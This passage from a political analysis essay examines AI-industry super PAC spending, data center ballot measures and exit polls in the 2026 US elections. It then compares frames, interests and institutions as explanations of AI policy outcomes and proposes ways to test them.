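Safe seats also let super PACs advertise excellent records despite losing many competitive races. White found that Fairshake, the crypto network that AI super PACs were modeled on, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In 2024 it took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

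But the wave isn't entirely separate from the AI debate. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In Texas, where Democrats won some of the night's most surprising victories, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) found data centers in their platforms at every level. If those messages helped create the wave, treating it purely as a rival explanation understates their effect. It would be better to compare the results of Democrats who talked about data centers with those of Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

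### What the advertisements were about

Campaign finance reports list who paid for an advertisement and which candidate the sponsor supported or opposed, but not the advertisement's argument. A group with AI money could attack a candidate over crime or praise one for military service, and voters might never learn why the group cared about the race. Leading the Future's defeats and Public First's victories therefore don't show that voters rejected the first group's promise of abundance or feared a catastrophe.

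Candidates delivered the clearest AI messages of the November campaign, and they used the power frame. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, promised to halt approvals of new data centers until the legislature could act. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". These messages identify somebody to blame and a harm that voters already experience.

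Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who said Amodei's essay had convinced him of the need to slow AI development, lost his race despite about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group. The group may have spent the money before he changed his mind, or it may have wanted a Republican Senate more than faster AI development. Either way, its spending is weak evidence of which frame he would have brought to Washington.

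### Data centers on the ballot

Voters could also express a view of the industry without choosing a party. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Gage uses a smaller count, 40 out of 41. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's description of those 41 as measures that would restrict construction. Lundry also included votes on whether to allow a project, and counted four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, as separate measures. In both counts, the side that wanted restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

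Lundry, a Republican data analyst, argues that wording mattered. The restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. But Lundry's other figures suggest that voters responded to what a measure would do rather than to its wording. The restrictive side averaged only 51% in the five of those nine that concerned general procedures, such as adopting zoning rules, so it must have averaged about 80% in the other four, slightly more than in the measures that named data centers.

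Commentators could each find their own cause in the results. Writing for Fox Business, Betz (2026) emphasized electricity costs, land use and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connected the results to pollution and to a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. Lundry saw a vote about the cost of living, with a data center as the one part of the problem people could vote against.

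Exit polls differ on how much AI and data centers influenced votes for Congress. In NBC's, 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor, compared with about 90% each for government corruption and the cost of living. The AP's survey found that about a quarter considered data centers crucial. In a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, 3% named them as the most important issue.

TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. When it asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, then asked the original question only of those who said yes. In that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference hard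 to dismiss. NBC's 56% is probably too high if its question worked like TrueDot's first version.

Even the lower figures are consistent with an effect in close races, but they offer little support for the risk-focused frame. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI.

### Three explanations and what they predict

People who explain policy by frames, interests or institutions often cite the same events. A fair comparison requires working out what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

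**Frames decide policy.** The diagnosis officials adopt makes some remedies look sensible and others irrelevant. If this is right, governments that accept a frame's account of the problem should usually adopt its remedy too. Two bills with similar contents and supporters should fare differently if their sponsors frame them differently.

**People choose frames that serve their interests.** On this view, people decide what they want and then look for a respectable argument. If so, they will keep the same policy when they change arguments, and provisions that would cost powerful groups money will disappear however the sponsors present them. Two cases fit the first prediction. Accelerationists moved from arguing about growth to arguing about China, and California business groups changed their argument between SB 1047 and SB 53, but both still wanted lighter rules.

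**Institutions filter the influence of frames as well as that of money, interests and events.** Whether a proposal passes depends mainly on who can block it, so the same frame should succeed where few people have to agree and fail where many do. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım connect this idea to Kingdon's by asking how institutions shape each of his streams.

The table checks these predictions against cases from earlier sections.

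| Case | Frames select policies | Interests select frames | Institutions filter both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 vetoed, SB 53 signed | Weak fit: Wiener presented both as moderate | Fits: the costliest duties disappeared | Fits: the governor could block either |
| Computing threshold in the EU's AI Act | Fits: safety researchers supplied the theory | Poor fit: the largest developers got new duties | Partial fit: a law was already under way |
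| Britain in 2023 | Partial fit: new agenda and institute, no binding rules | Fits: companies kept their freedom | Poor fit: Sunak had a majority |
| Moratorium on state laws, removed 99–1 | Partial fit: opponents shared a story | Fits: groups defended laws that protected them | Fits: supporters needed the Senate |
| Senate safety talks in 2026 | Poor fit: shared concern, no bill | Partial fit: AI companies disagreed | Fits: several people could stop it |
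| White House Accord | Poor fit: Trump rejected the diagnosis | Fits: no penalties | Fits: nobody had to vote |
| Local data center measures | Partial fit: messages matched residents' worries | Partial fit: residents expected to pay | Fits: voters decided directly |

The institutional explanation does best in the table, but the test was easy. Most proposals fail in Washington, so a theory that predicts a proposal will fail whenever several people can block it will usually be right. The theory also doesn't explain why the EU chose a computing threshold over some other rule. Britain is the most useful case against it, because Sunak's government could have passed binding rules and chose not to.

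Interests do not easily explain the EU's rules, which imposed unwanted duties on the biggest companies. Defenders of the interest explanation might reply that large companies secretly welcome rules that burden small rivals. But if interests can explain both fighting a rule and accepting it, the explanation predicts nothing. To test it, researchers would have to write down what each group wants before the group takes a position.

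Frames explain policy best in the EU and Britain, where officials faced a new issue, had little time, and could turn to people with a worked-out theory. This is consistent with Kingdon, and Berry and colleagues' study doesn't contradict it, because that study didn't cover the period when an issue first takes shape. Once American companies, states and safety groups had settled positions, accepting the warning about AI no longer led officials to adopt the proposed remedy.

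Another reader might judge the cases in the table differently, especially where the fit is partial. These cases also probably make framing look more important than a random sample of AI bills would, because people argued conspicuously about framing in them.

### What would identify a framing effect

A researcher would need to vary the frame while keeping the bill, its cost and its supporters the same. An advocacy group could do this by randomly sending legislators one of two briefings on the same bill and counting who co-sponsors it. The effect might be small. If 5% of legislators would sign after one briefing and 7% after the other, the group would need about 2,200 legislators for each version to detect the difference. That is well over half of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, and colleagues who compared their briefings would spoil the experiment.

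Dated drafts of laws would help where researchers cannot randomize. If a phrase or threshold appeared in an advocate's paper, then in a meeting record and then in the next draft of a law, that sequence would be stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between the paper and the final text alone. For elections, researchers would need to collect the advertisements and code them by subject. They could then compare voters on either side of a television market's boundary, who live in similar places but see different advertisements.

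The new Congress offers another chance to test these explanations by making predictions in advance. The main frames and interest groups will be much the same in January 2027, but Democrats will decide which bills get a vote, and Trump will still have his veto. If institutions matter most, AI safety bills should get much further in Congress, even if their sponsors repeat the arguments of 2026. If the sponsors' disagreement over state laws was the main obstacle, the bills should stall again under friendlier leaders.
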